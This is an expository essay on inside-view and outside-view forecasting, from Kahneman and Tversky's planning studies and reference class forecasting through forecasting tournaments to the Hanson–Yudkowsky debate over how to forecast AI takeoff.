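# Inside-view reasoning and distrust of reference classes among rationalist AI forecasters

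## Forecasting from cases and forecasting from causes

A forecaster who takes the inside view starts from the particulars of the case, usually with a model of what causes what, and works out what should happen. One who takes the outside view sets most of those particulars aside, looks up how similar cases turned out, and expects a similar result. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s, mainly as a warning to people who plan things. The rationalists, a community that grew up around two blogs on reasoning and bias, adopted the distinction in the 2000s, and some of them later became professional forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI). They admired the outside view at first, but many of them stopped trusting it for AI.

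### Two kinds of information

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977; published as a journal paper in 1979) divides what a forecaster can know into singular and distributional information. Singular information is about the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information, which the paper also calls base-rate data, is about the outcomes of similar cases, such as how other novels sell. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a set of past cases, called the reference class. If four in ten teams that start a textbook never finish it, the base rate of failure is 40% and the reference class is teams that start a textbook.

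Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely too heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and neglect statistics even when they have them. In planning, this neglect predictably leads to optimism, mostly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the suppliers deliver, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. If there are twenty such conditions, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A planner can therefore be right that each mishap is unlikely and still be wrong to expect an opening on time. Kahneman and Tversky called this step-by-step reasoning the "internal approach". Their alternative, the "external approach", is to estimate from how long such projects usually take, without listing the possible mishaps.

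The now standard terms "inside view" and "outside view" came later. Dan Lovallo, a business scholar, recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Kahneman came up with them around 1993, though Kahneman credits himself and Tversky. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) argues that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat problems as unique, so they forecast from their plans for success and ignore the results of earlier plans. On this account, the feeling that one's own case is unique, which people often have about AI, is a common symptom of a bad forecast.

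### The curriculum committee

Kahneman's standard illustration comes from 1976, when he was running a team that was writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year of Friday meetings, the team had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and had run a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to get a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

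Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education, how other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from nothing had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox said, with some embarrassment, that about 40% of them had given up. Among the rest, he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman asked whether the present team was at least better than those, and Fox said it was a bit below average.

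In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman says the team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then he had left the country and the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

Fox had known the base rate all along, yet his own estimate had agreed with everyone else's. Until Kahneman asked, it had not occurred to him that what he knew about other teams had any bearing on this one. The estimates also left out the possibility that the team would give up, as about four in ten of the others had. Where the team did reason from evidence, it relied on the two chapters already written, which were easier than the others and dated from the weeks when enthusiasm was highest. Nobody could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic muddles that followed. The outside view allows for such troubles without identifying them, because the other teams had troubles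 of their own.

The story is weak evidence for the method. Kahneman himself called the close match between forecast and outcome "surely a fluke", and one man supplied the reference class from memory. Stronger evidence comes from experiments on planning and from forecasting tournaments.

### A kitchen, forecast twice

Suppose a couple want to redo a small kitchen. They budget $11,000 for cabinets, $6,000 for appliances, $4,000 for worktops, and $7,000 for a fitter, a plumber and an electrician, which comes to $28,000. To be safe, they add a tenth and round the total to $31,000. The fitter thinks the work will take six weeks, so they allow two months. This is a sensible inside view, and it contains a small causal model of which parts the job needs, what they cost, and the order of the work.

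An outside view can start from a survey of American homeowners by the home-renovation website Houzz (2026). Among those who did a major remodel of a kitchen under 200 square feet, replacing at least all the cabinets and appliances, the median spend was $35,000, and the top tenth spent $93,000 or more. Building work on kitchens of all sizes lasted 5.8 months on average, after 9.5 months of planning. So the forecast from cases is about $35,000, with a real chance of two or three times that, and perhaps half a year of building work.

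The two cost figures are close, but the spread and the schedule differ. The couple's list gives a single number with a little padding, while the survey shows a long tail of higher costs and almost nothing on the low side. Across renovations of every kind, 37% of homeowners went over budget, 35% hit it, and 3% came in under. The remaining quarter never set a budget, so about half of the households that had one overspent.

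The list left out hidden problems, such as rotten joists, and later changes to the plan. Of those who overspent in the Houzz survey, 22% had run into unexpected construction problems, but 35% had chosen more expensive materials than they planned, and 31% had changed the scope or design midway. A couple pricing a new kitchen in March will not think to budget for the changes they will want by June.

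The survey also leaves out the appliances already in this couple's garage, the fixed price in the fitter's contract, and the fact that one of them is a plumber. Ignoring a signed contract in favour of a national median would be a mistake too.

The base rate for overspending is either a half or three-quarters, depending on the survey. The higher figure comes from a different poll of 1,000 homeowners, reported by the Associated Press in Fortune (2024), in which more than three-quarters had gone over budget. About 32% had at some point stopped a renovation before the end because of unexpected costs, an outcome that, as with the 40% of curriculum teams, nobody plans for. The couple could reasonably prefer a third class, such as this fitter's last ten kitchens. Kahneman and Tversky described the same difficulty in forecasting sales of a new book, where the class could be other books by the same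 author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The widest class has the most data but mixes unlike things, while the author's own books are close comparisons but may be too few to show how far sales can range. They leaned towards the topic. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turned their idea into a working procedure for transport projects, called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first chooses a class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a true comparison, then establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class and places the new project within it.

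None of this requires throwing the couple's list away. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way of combining the two views, which they offered as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate from the particulars and then judges how well estimates of that kind track reality, expressed as a correlation ρ between predictions and outcomes. The estimate then moves towards the class average:

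forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Their example is an editor who expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a ρ of roughly 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus one). The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. A ρ of one would leave his forecast at 12,000, while a ρ of zero would reduce it to 4,000, the same as for any other book of its type.

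Weak judgment does little to reduce uncertainty. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of plausible outcomes for one case is the range for the whole class multiplied by the square root of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's judgments and actual outcomes. A forecaster with real but modest insight, at a ρ of 0.4, is justified in narrowing the range by only 8%.

The formula makes the dispute between the two views a matter of degree. How much to trust reasoning from particulars depends on how well such reasoning has done. In publishing, forecasters can check this because there are thousands of books with a sales figure for each.

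### The rationalists and their forecasters

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky were the main early writers on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in 2006. Hanson is best known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Over about three years he wrote a long series of essays, known as the Sequences, on cognitive biases and Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. In 2009 he founded LessWrong as a spin-off of the blog, and it became the rationalist community's main forum.

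People who learned to reason from these blogs were taught to attach numbers to their beliefs and distrust their own plans, and the outside view was one of their basic tools. LessWrong's reference page on the inside and outside views gives an example close to Kahneman's. Someone who completes a fifth of a project each day expects to finish in five days. But if they finished all their earlier projects just before the deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, thirty days is the better guess. The page also notes that the meaning of "outside view" has since expanded beyond this.

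Two later figures matter as much for AI. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, led work at OpenAI on getting language models to do what people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of runaway AI progress published in 2025. Both have written extensively on LessWrong. The four disagree about method and conclusions. Hanson has defended reference classes against Yudkowsky for well over a decade, and Christiano and Yudkowsky both reason from causes but expect the transition to advanced AI to go quite differently.

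### An event with no past cases

They disagree mostly about AI timelines and takeoff. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, such as doing nearly any intellectual job as well as a person. Two forecasters who give different dates may have different levels in mind. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI that is far more capable. People call an abrupt takeoff "hard" or "fast" and a gradual one "soft" or "slow".

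Forecasters have no past AI takeoffs to consult, and the founding texts can support either forecasting from cases or forecasting from causes in that situation. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that many prediction problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant distributional information, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. For those, they wrote, the expert must rely exclusively on singular information (evidence about the particular case). An AI forecaster who builds a causal model and ignores reference classes could claim to be following this advice.

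But Kahneman and Tversky also had ways of finding a reference class where none seemed to exist. One was to change the quantity being compared. The costs of development projects in different technologies can't be compared, but their percentage overruns can be compared quite well. Another was to use a broader category, such as estimating England's future share of the market in urban transport systems from its share in advanced technologies generally. The second method also works for AI. One can ask how long other fields took to reach their most ambitious goals, or how often people who announced an imminent transformation were right. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, makes it look more unique than it is, and this warning applies to AI forecasters, who tend to be intensely involved in their subject.

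They also anticipated the objection that their procedure would almost never predict an exceptional outcome, one beyond anything previously observed. They answered that a fallible forecaster can keep a chance of catching the few real exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. That is a strong reply when the forecaster has many cases and errors in either direction are about equally harmful. It is weaker as advice about preparing for a single event that would be very harmful to miss, though that harm does not make the event more probable. Flyvbjerg, a firm advocate of the outside view, concedes that it may fail on unprecedented outcomes and that good reference classes are harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies.

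In a passage that appears in the LessWrong essay *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Yudkowsky argues that the outside view wins on problems "drawn from a barrel of causally similar problems" but fails on "new things under the Sun", where people only argue about which cases count as similar. For those he would fall back on causal reasoning, without claiming much precision for it. Few of his opponents would deny that the outside view wins on causally similar problems, but they dispute who gets to decide that AI isn't one of them, and they point out that the person saying so usually has a causal model to promote.

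The editor's formula needs a class average and a ρ, and a forecaster has to guess both for the arrival of human-level AI. Nobody agrees on the reference class, and there are no earlier arrivals on which to score anyone's causal reasoning. Which method to trust therefore has to be judged indirectly, by how well each has forecast past events that resemble this one in some respect both sides accept.

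## What experiments and tournaments show about base rates

The best-known tests of the two views use deadlines, because predictions about them can be scored within weeks. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, ran five studies of students' predictions about their own work. The planning fallacy, a term from Kahneman and Tversky, is the belief that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late.

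### Students and their deadlines

The first study covered 37 psychology students in Ontario who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each gave a best estimate of the submission date, along with dates that assumed everything went as well or as badly as possible. The 33 who finished before the records closed had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. Fewer than a third of all 37 students met their best estimate, and fewer than half met their worst-case date.

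Still, the students who predicted a later date did tend to finish later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, a high ρ in the editor's formula, but the average prediction was three weeks off. The students could tell from the particulars how their thesis compared with other people's, but as a group they misjudged how long a thesis takes.

Students showed the same pattern on everyday tasks. They expected to finish a piece of coursework in 5.8 days and took 10.7, and expected to finish chores such as fixing a bicycle in 5.0 days and took 9.2. On average, they were 74% sure they would meet their coursework predictions, and 37% did. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest.

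In a third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for getting the work done, and 3% concerned things that might go wrong. Another 7% concerned past experiences, nearly all of them successes.

In the fourth study, Buehler and colleagues tested the remedy on 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer tutorial. The computer logged when they finished. A control group simply predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a "recall" group described how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A "relevant" group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this time if they behaved as usual and wrote a plausible story of how that might happen.

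| | Control | Recall | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average miss in either direction (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Students in the recall group, who only had to remember the past, reported that they normally finish about a day before the deadline, but still predicted as optimistically as the control group. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to connect the past to the present task.

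The last row of the table, which gets much less attention than the others, shows that the relevant group's predictions were no closer to the truth than anyone else's. The group's errors fell on both sides of the true value and cancelled out in the average, so the outside view removed the bias without making the typical forecast more accurate.

Copying the base rate outright would have been less accurate than the control group's predictions. The students said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, but this time they finished nearly four days before it. A forecast taken straight from their own record would have been about two and a half days too late on average, while the control group's predictions were 1.3 days too early. Buehler and colleagues concluded that the students were right to expect to beat their record, but expected to beat it by too much. In the fifth study, students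 predicting when somebody else would finish made more use of past experience and overestimated how long that person would take.

Two later experiments by the same researchers are the ones most rationalists know, because Yudkowsky described them in his Sequences essay *Planning Fallacy*. In one, some people wrote down exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others gave only a date, which was four days before Christmas on average. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in more detail made the forecasts less accurate without making people finish earlier.

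In the other experiment, Japanese students predicted when they would finish their essays. According to Yudkowsky, they expected to finish ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished. The ten-day figure is doubtful, because a 2010 review by Buehler and others gives 1.7 days. With that figure, the students' inside view was off by less than a day.

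Not every study finds an optimistic bias in people's plans. Pychyl, Morin and Salmon (2000), in *Procrastination and the Planning Fallacy*, compared 32 undergraduates' study plans before two midterm exams with logs of what they did and found no overall optimism. Reference class forecasting, which is meant to correct the bias, has also had mixed results. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (2020), Friesdorf tested it on people's personal projects in four studies with 1,425 participants, and it reduced the bias in three of them. In two earlier studies, she found that people who knew they tended to finish late made predictions just as optimistic as everyone else's.

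### A tram line in Edinburgh

Construction is a harder test because more money is at stake and planners may have reasons to underestimate costs. Flyvbjerg described the first practical use of his procedure, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The planners estimated a base cost of £255 million and added a contingency of about 25%, for a total of £320 million.

The forecasters first chose a reference class of 46 earlier rail projects whose budgets and final costs were both on record. They then worked out the distribution of overruns. Half of the projects had overrun by 40% or less, and four in five by 57% or less. Finally, they placed the tram line in this distribution, which meant deciding how much risk of an overrun the city could tolerate. The planners needed to add 40% to the base estimate, for a total of £357 million, to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57%, for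 £400 million, to have an 80% chance.

The planners' own contingency was smaller than the median overrun, so if the tram was an ordinary rail project, their budget was more likely than not too small. The method works whether past estimates were low because planners fooled themselves or because they misled their funders, as Flyvbjerg argues they often do, since past overruns reflect both. London's £15 billion Crossrail was another early project to use the method.

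Edinburgh built a single shortened tram line from parts of two planned routes. It opened in 2014, years late, and cost £776 million, 42% over its £545 million funding limit. The project had changed too much for this result to test the £400 million forecast, and one outcome could not have confirmed a distribution.

The method is hard to test on many projects because a cost forecast can change the cost. Students' predictions did not affect when they finished the tutorial, but a project given a bigger budget may well spend it. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in their review, *Reference class forecasting*, that the method's use in policy has spread while questions remain about its validity and limits. There is much stronger evidence that large projects overrun than that this correction makes their forecasts more accurate.

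### Weighting the past by similarity

Flyvbjerg's procedure counts all 46 rail projects equally, though some of them surely resembled an Edinburgh tram more than others did. Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer examined a way of using that information in *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (2012). The forecaster collects a set of past cases, rates how similar each one is to the present case, and takes an average in which the more similar cases count for more:

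forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here each y is a past outcome and each s is a similarity rating. Suppose three earlier films earned $40 million, $60 million and $200 million, and a studio rates their similarity to its new film at 5, 3 and 1. The plain average is $100 million. The weighted forecast is (200 + 180 + 200) ÷ 9, or about $64 million, which is lower than the average because the studio rated the $200 million film least similar to the new one.

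In one of their two studies, private equity investors forecast the return on a deal they were working on and then named comparable past deals. They expected a clearly higher return from the current deal than the comparable deals had earned, and many of the optimists lowered their forecasts after making the comparison. In the other study, which used film revenues, similarity-weighted forecasts were more accurate than forecasts based on the one or two analogies that people tend to choose on their own.

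This makes the outside view less mechanical than it sounds. Rating similarity means judging which features matter, and that requires some idea of what causes what. If the studio thinks the star sells the film, it will weight the star's earlier films heavily, and if it thinks the genre does, it will weight other thrillers. The studio can also cheat by rating the hits as more similar. Rating the cases before looking up their outcomes prevents this, provided the forecaster doesn't already know them.

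### Four years of scored forecasts

The largest body of evidence comes from politics. After the intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons, the American intelligence agencies set up a research body, IARPA, which paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won. Each year its volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, the questions looked ahead between a few weeks and several months.

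The organisers scored every forecast with the Brier score, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 75% to something that then happens, and scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

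Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so exaggerating to look bold or hedging to look safe makes their expected score worse. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, their expected score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 4(q − p), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

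A base rate gives a forecaster a starting point on such a question. Suppose a country has tested 24 missiles in the past ten years, roughly at random, and the question covers the next three months. The expected number of tests is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. If no test comes, that forecast scores 0.405. A forecaster who also knew that the country had just agreed to a moratorium, and lowered the forecast to 20%, would score 0.08. In the tournament, each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and the score on a question was the average over all the days, so forecasters scored better if they were right early and kept up with the news.

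Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit their team's win over the simple average of the crowd to four things: training against bias, teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, grouping the best performers together as "superforecasters", and better algorithms for combining forecasts. The training covered base rates.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed that training over all four years in *Developing expert political judgment*. The project randomly assigned forecasters to a training module of less than an hour or to no training. The first year had two modules. One taught probabilistic reasoning, including comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and base rates, and improved Brier scores by 10% over the untrained group. The other taught scenario thinking (questioning assumptions, finding the key causal drivers, and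 considering best and worst cases) and improved scores by 11%.

In the only year when the experiment separated them, the scenario lesson, which was built around causes, helped as much as the lesson built around base rates. This makes it hard to cite the project as proof that the outside view beats the inside view, although the scenario lesson also warned against common biases and so was not purely inside-view. From the second year the project merged the two lessons, and the combined training gave gains of 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years.

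The evidence for comparison classes in particular comes from the fourth year. Trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten taught principles they had used in explaining a forecast, and Chang and colleagues compared the ticks with the scores across 6,714 explanations. When they tested the ten principles together, only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to better accuracy. The principles about politics, such as understanding the key players and their institutions, were not linked to better accuracy as a group.

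This is a correlation, though, and it relies on forecasters' own accounts of their reasoning. Chang and colleagues scored each forecast relative to others on the same question, so easy questions can't explain the result. But people who are already good at forecasting may be more likely to look up base rates. Chang and colleagues also say they designed the training to win a tournament, not to isolate the effect of each principle.

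The study does undercut the claim that base rates are useless for events that look unique. Sceptics had called many of its questions one of a kind, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone in 2014, but using comparison classes was associated with better forecasts on those questions too.

### What Tetlock recommends

Tetlock advises forecasters to begin with a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case, though people sometimes cite him as saying that a good forecaster ignores those details. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he describes a family's house, jobs, young son and live-in grandmother, and asks how likely they are to own a pet. Most readers start from the family. A superforecaster first finds out what share of American households own a pet, which was about 62%, and then asks whether the son or the grandmother should move the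 figure up or down.

Starting with the base rate matters because people anchor on the first number they think of and adjust too little. Someone who begins with a story about the family may start at 90% or 20%, depending on the story, while someone who begins with the base rate starts from a number that is at least sensible for an ordinary household. Tetlock then wants forecasters to make plenty of use of the inside view. His superforecasters break a question into parts, ask what would have to be true for each answer, and look for evidence on those points. One of the book's rules is to strike the right balance between the inside and outside views.

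In his essay, Yudkowsky advises readers to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore the special properties of their own, but this advice is for personal planning and would be a poor rule for a forecaster with news of a missile moratorium. It is a decent rule of thumb for a student with an essay due, because most of the special properties that come to mind are reasons the work will go well.

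### Longer ranges

In all of these studies, the forecasters had plenty of past cases to draw on and, except on the big construction projects, found out fairly soon how they had done. Yudkowsky argues that success under such conditions does not carry over to AI. Some data bear on one part of that argument, whether forecasts stay accurate when they look years ahead.

Tetlock's earlier research is the main source. From the 1980s until 2003 he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, many of them about events several years away, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts did only a little better than chance on average, and their accuracy fell most of the way to chance for events about five years away. Simple rules, such as assuming the recent rate of change will continue, did better than most of the experts.

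The experts who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The second group did worst on long-range questions in their own field. This is a problem for people who rely on a single causal model to forecast far ahead, but less so for those who hold a model loosely and combine it with others, as the better experts did.

In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that ran for up to 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so knowledge of a subject can improve forecasts decades ahead, at least on some questions. But nuclear status and borders rarely change, and "nothing will happen" is a strong base rate for almost any country in almost any year.

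Luke Muehlhauser looked for more evidence of this kind in a 2019 survey for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He found that most old long-range forecasts are hard to score because they usually lack probabilities and are often too vague for anyone to say whether they came true.

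## Why the early rationalists praised the outside view and then limited it

Hanson was recommending the outside view to people who think about future technology before either of the rationalist blogs existed. In October 2005 he sent *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* to a mailing list of Extropians, enthusiasts for using technology to overcome human limits. The message passed on a book review by Tetlock and Mellers that described Kahneman's two ways of forecasting. Hanson (2005) then asked whether people on the list overestimated technical change because they pictured the process that would produce an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations had taken.

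Later in the thread Hanson argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He pointed to simple linear models, which add up a few measurements with fixed weights and often predict better than experts using intuition. He also warned that forecasters may bias the result if they leave out some cases because they know which way those cases would push the answer.

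### A cure for bias

In July 2007 Hanson made the same case in an Overcoming Bias post, *Beware the Inside View*. He had spent the Fourth of July on a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he felt sure he had tried a piece everywhere it could go, and he was tempted to conclude that pieces were missing. A relative had already opened the box and done the puzzle, so that was possible. But people who can't find a piece usually feel this way, and they are usually wrong, much like novice programmers who can't find a bug and blame the compiler.

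Hanson thought that in most, and perhaps all, ways of overcoming bias, "we allow an outside view to overrule an inside view". That left him asking which outside views are valid and what would motivate anyone to use them.

One commenter claimed to have done very well at fantasy baseball by watching as little baseball as possible and reading only the box scores and injury reports, while competitors watched constantly and benched any player who looked bad that week. The commenter doubted that the trick would work elsewhere. Another suggested taking the outside view first, then returning to the inside view to work out how the outsider's answer could be true. Hanson agreed that this should add information, provided one could resist relying on it too much.

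Two months later Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* gave similar advice to anyone with a project to finish, on the condition that the project was broadly similar to earlier ones. Christmas shopping and student essays meet this condition so easily that a reader could overlook it, but Yudkowsky's later argument about AI depends on it.

### Plato and the candle

Yudkowsky set out the limits of the outside view in 2008, beginning with a dialogue called *The Outside View's Domain*. It criticizes an argument from Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates says that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must likewise come from death, and our souls must survive in between. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Plato uses Kahneman's ideas to defend this argument. When his opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that dying and sleeping are different things, Plato answers that every manager of a late software project also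 says his case is different, and concludes that pointing out similarities must be better than pointing out differences.

If Plato's rule held, no analogy could be ruled out. Phaecrinon instead compares life to a candle, which burns down and does not relight the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes, not candles, and neither can show the other to be wrong.

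Phaecrinon's better argument is that the engineers who first landed people on the Moon must have known in advance that their design would work, because very few of the possible arrangements of metal, tubes and fuel would land there. No one had landed there before, so they worked it out from the behaviour of the parts. Plato replies that engineers have often made such calculations and been right, so the outside view itself supports trusting them. He says we should not trust attempts to model the internals where no such record exists.

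That is a good reply, and it is close to what Hanson later said about AI. Phaecrinon answers that people who argue about how a thing works can eventually find out who was right, while people who start from different reference classes cannot settle their dispute. Yudkowsky has Plato object that a method can make disputes easier to settle and still give worse answers. Phaecrinon never refutes this. He says that reasoning about the internals of something new is difficult and very uncertain, but that the evidence is sometimes so lopsided that one may draw a tentative conclusion.

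### The weak inside view

Later that year the two men argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself until it became overwhelmingly powerful. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. Yudkowsky explained his method early in the debate, in *The Weak Inside View*, dated 18 November 2008. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson had suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against known growth-rate curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, because it had never occurred to him that the theory ought to produce numbers.

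Yudkowsky's argument starts from cases where detailed causal forecasts work. If engineers can predict each part precisely, they can calculate an outcome nobody has seen, such as the path of the first moon rocket or the behaviour of a computer chip that hasn't been made yet. He called this the strong inside view. It fails for a textbook or a software project, where nobody can list the troubles in advance and people are too optimistic. He said forecasters should expect the usual spread of results in those cases and ignore reasons why this time will be better.

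Yudkowsky had made this mistake with AI himself. In his early writing he followed the roboticist Hans Moravec in extrapolating Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to the date when computers would match the human brain. He gave this up when he realised that the hardware a mind needs depends on its algorithms and on how clever the programmers are. The seemingly precise date therefore depended on a quantity that nobody knew. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, also from 2008, he called Moore's law a red herring and denied that anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive.

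Yudkowsky also distrusted past statistics when the causes behind them change. Moore's law was again his main example. Human engineers keep it going, so its pace depends partly on how fast they think. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended the curve well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky argued that if machines like that are designing the chips, the past trend came from a different process. He did not object to extending the line from 2008 to 2015, because the same sort of people would be doing the work throughout.

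A later post in the debate gave a simpler example. Suppose a $100 bond pays 10% a year and its owner spends the interest. After thirty years the owner has received $300. Reinvesting the interest at the same rate would have earned about $1,645. Total interest grows linearly when it is spent (y = m·t), while the investment grows exponentially when interest is reinvested (dy/dt = m·y). A forecaster with thirty years of data on the first arrangement would badly underestimate the second, however good the data were. Yudkowsky expected AI to cause a similar shift, because AI systems that improve AI would feed their output back into the process that made them.

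He also mentioned house prices, which had risen for a long time and then fallen. This is a weaker example because, as he said himself, nothing tremendous had changed in how property markets work. It shows that trends can break without a change in causes. It gives no reason to think that someone reasoning about causes would have seen the fall coming, though some people did predict it well enough to make money.

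Neither method works well for something new whose parts nobody can predict precisely. For such cases Yudkowsky recommended the weak inside view, in which the forecaster pictures the causal process and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. He would say that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve. He was sure that technology would advance faster if better-designed minds ran a million times faster than human engineers, and he would be "downright indignant" if it didn't.

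Readers found several problems with this. One commenter pointed out that computers already did much of the work of designing chips, and that each generation needed more of their help to keep the same pace because the easy improvements were gone. The commenter added that people who followed the graph of Moore's law had historically done well, unlike those who bet on faster or slower progress. Yudkowsky answered that even a hundredfold gain would be absurdly little for ten million years' worth of thinking, but he admitted he didn't know how to take the disagreement further.

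The commenter's point is strong for modest machine help, where rising difficulty can cancel the gain, but it weakens as the gain approaches a millionfold. Yudkowsky chose an extreme case that makes the support look lopsided. Forecasters mostly face cases in between, where careful people disagree about whether the support is lopsided.

Another commenter complained that a prediction without a date can never fail, because its author can always say that it hasn't come true yet. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't produce numbers from nothing and shouldn't pretend to know when AI would start improving itself. He was right not to make up a date, but vague predictions are hard to score, which is a serious drawback in an untested method.

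Yudkowsky also conceded that his three-way division of problems was to some extent a justification he found after he had already given up numerical forecasts of AI. The justification may still be right, but it would be more persuasive if he had worked it out on other subjects before applying it to AI.

### Tested and untested abstractions

Hanson replied the next day. He disliked the choice between "surface analogies" and "inside views", and preferred to talk about abstractions, which are descriptions that neglect some details to emphasise others. For example, calculating how hard a hammer hits requires its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in the recoil, while calculating the cost of carrying it in a tool kit requires its volume and mass. Comparing the hammer to a mask of similar colour and texture is superficial for someone packing the kit, but sensible for someone choosing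 a wall decoration. On this account, no feature is deep or shallow in itself, and an abstraction is judged by whether it has proved useful for the question at hand.

Hanson took his abstractions from research on innovation and economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades on many different events. These abstractions let him treat the arrival of humans, farming and industry as comparable speed-ups, though he saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. He said that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions of his own, which few other analysts had adopted and nobody had a history of applying to diverse events. Hanson therefore thought Yudkowsky had to show why anyone should trust them about AI.

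Yudkowsky answered that people who compare cases have already used causal reasoning to decide which cases are alike. One can predict that Socrates will die from hemlock because other people have, or by working out what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle, without ever having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky thought the tool kit example also relied on causal reasoning. Volume and mass aren't enough to tell whether something is easy to carry, since a thin ten-foot pin has little volume but is very awkward. People notice this as soon as they picture the packing, and then they redraw the category. So in Yudkowsky's opinion, Hanson had an inside view too, but an unstated one. Hanson used the word "singularity" both for past speed-ups such as farming and for the coming of self-improving AI. Yudkowsky objected that by using one word for both, Hanson had already assumed most of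 his conclusion.

Yudkowsky is right that sorting cases into reference classes takes a causal judgment, just as rating the similarity of two films does. Hanson could accept this, because he objected to relying on causal judgments that people hadn't checked. Everyone agrees about the ten-foot pin because everyone has tried to fit things into bags, but nobody has comparable experience with a self-improving AI.

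In *Test Near, Apply Far*, another post in the debate, Hanson turned his complaint into a general rule. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should reason about unfamiliar things using only theories that have worked on familiar ones. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets could forecast distant events. He said they could, but that companies should find out whether the markets work by running many short-term questions and comparing the answers with those from other methods. Likewise, someone who explains the great voids in the universe with a new kind of matter should look for that matter nearby first.

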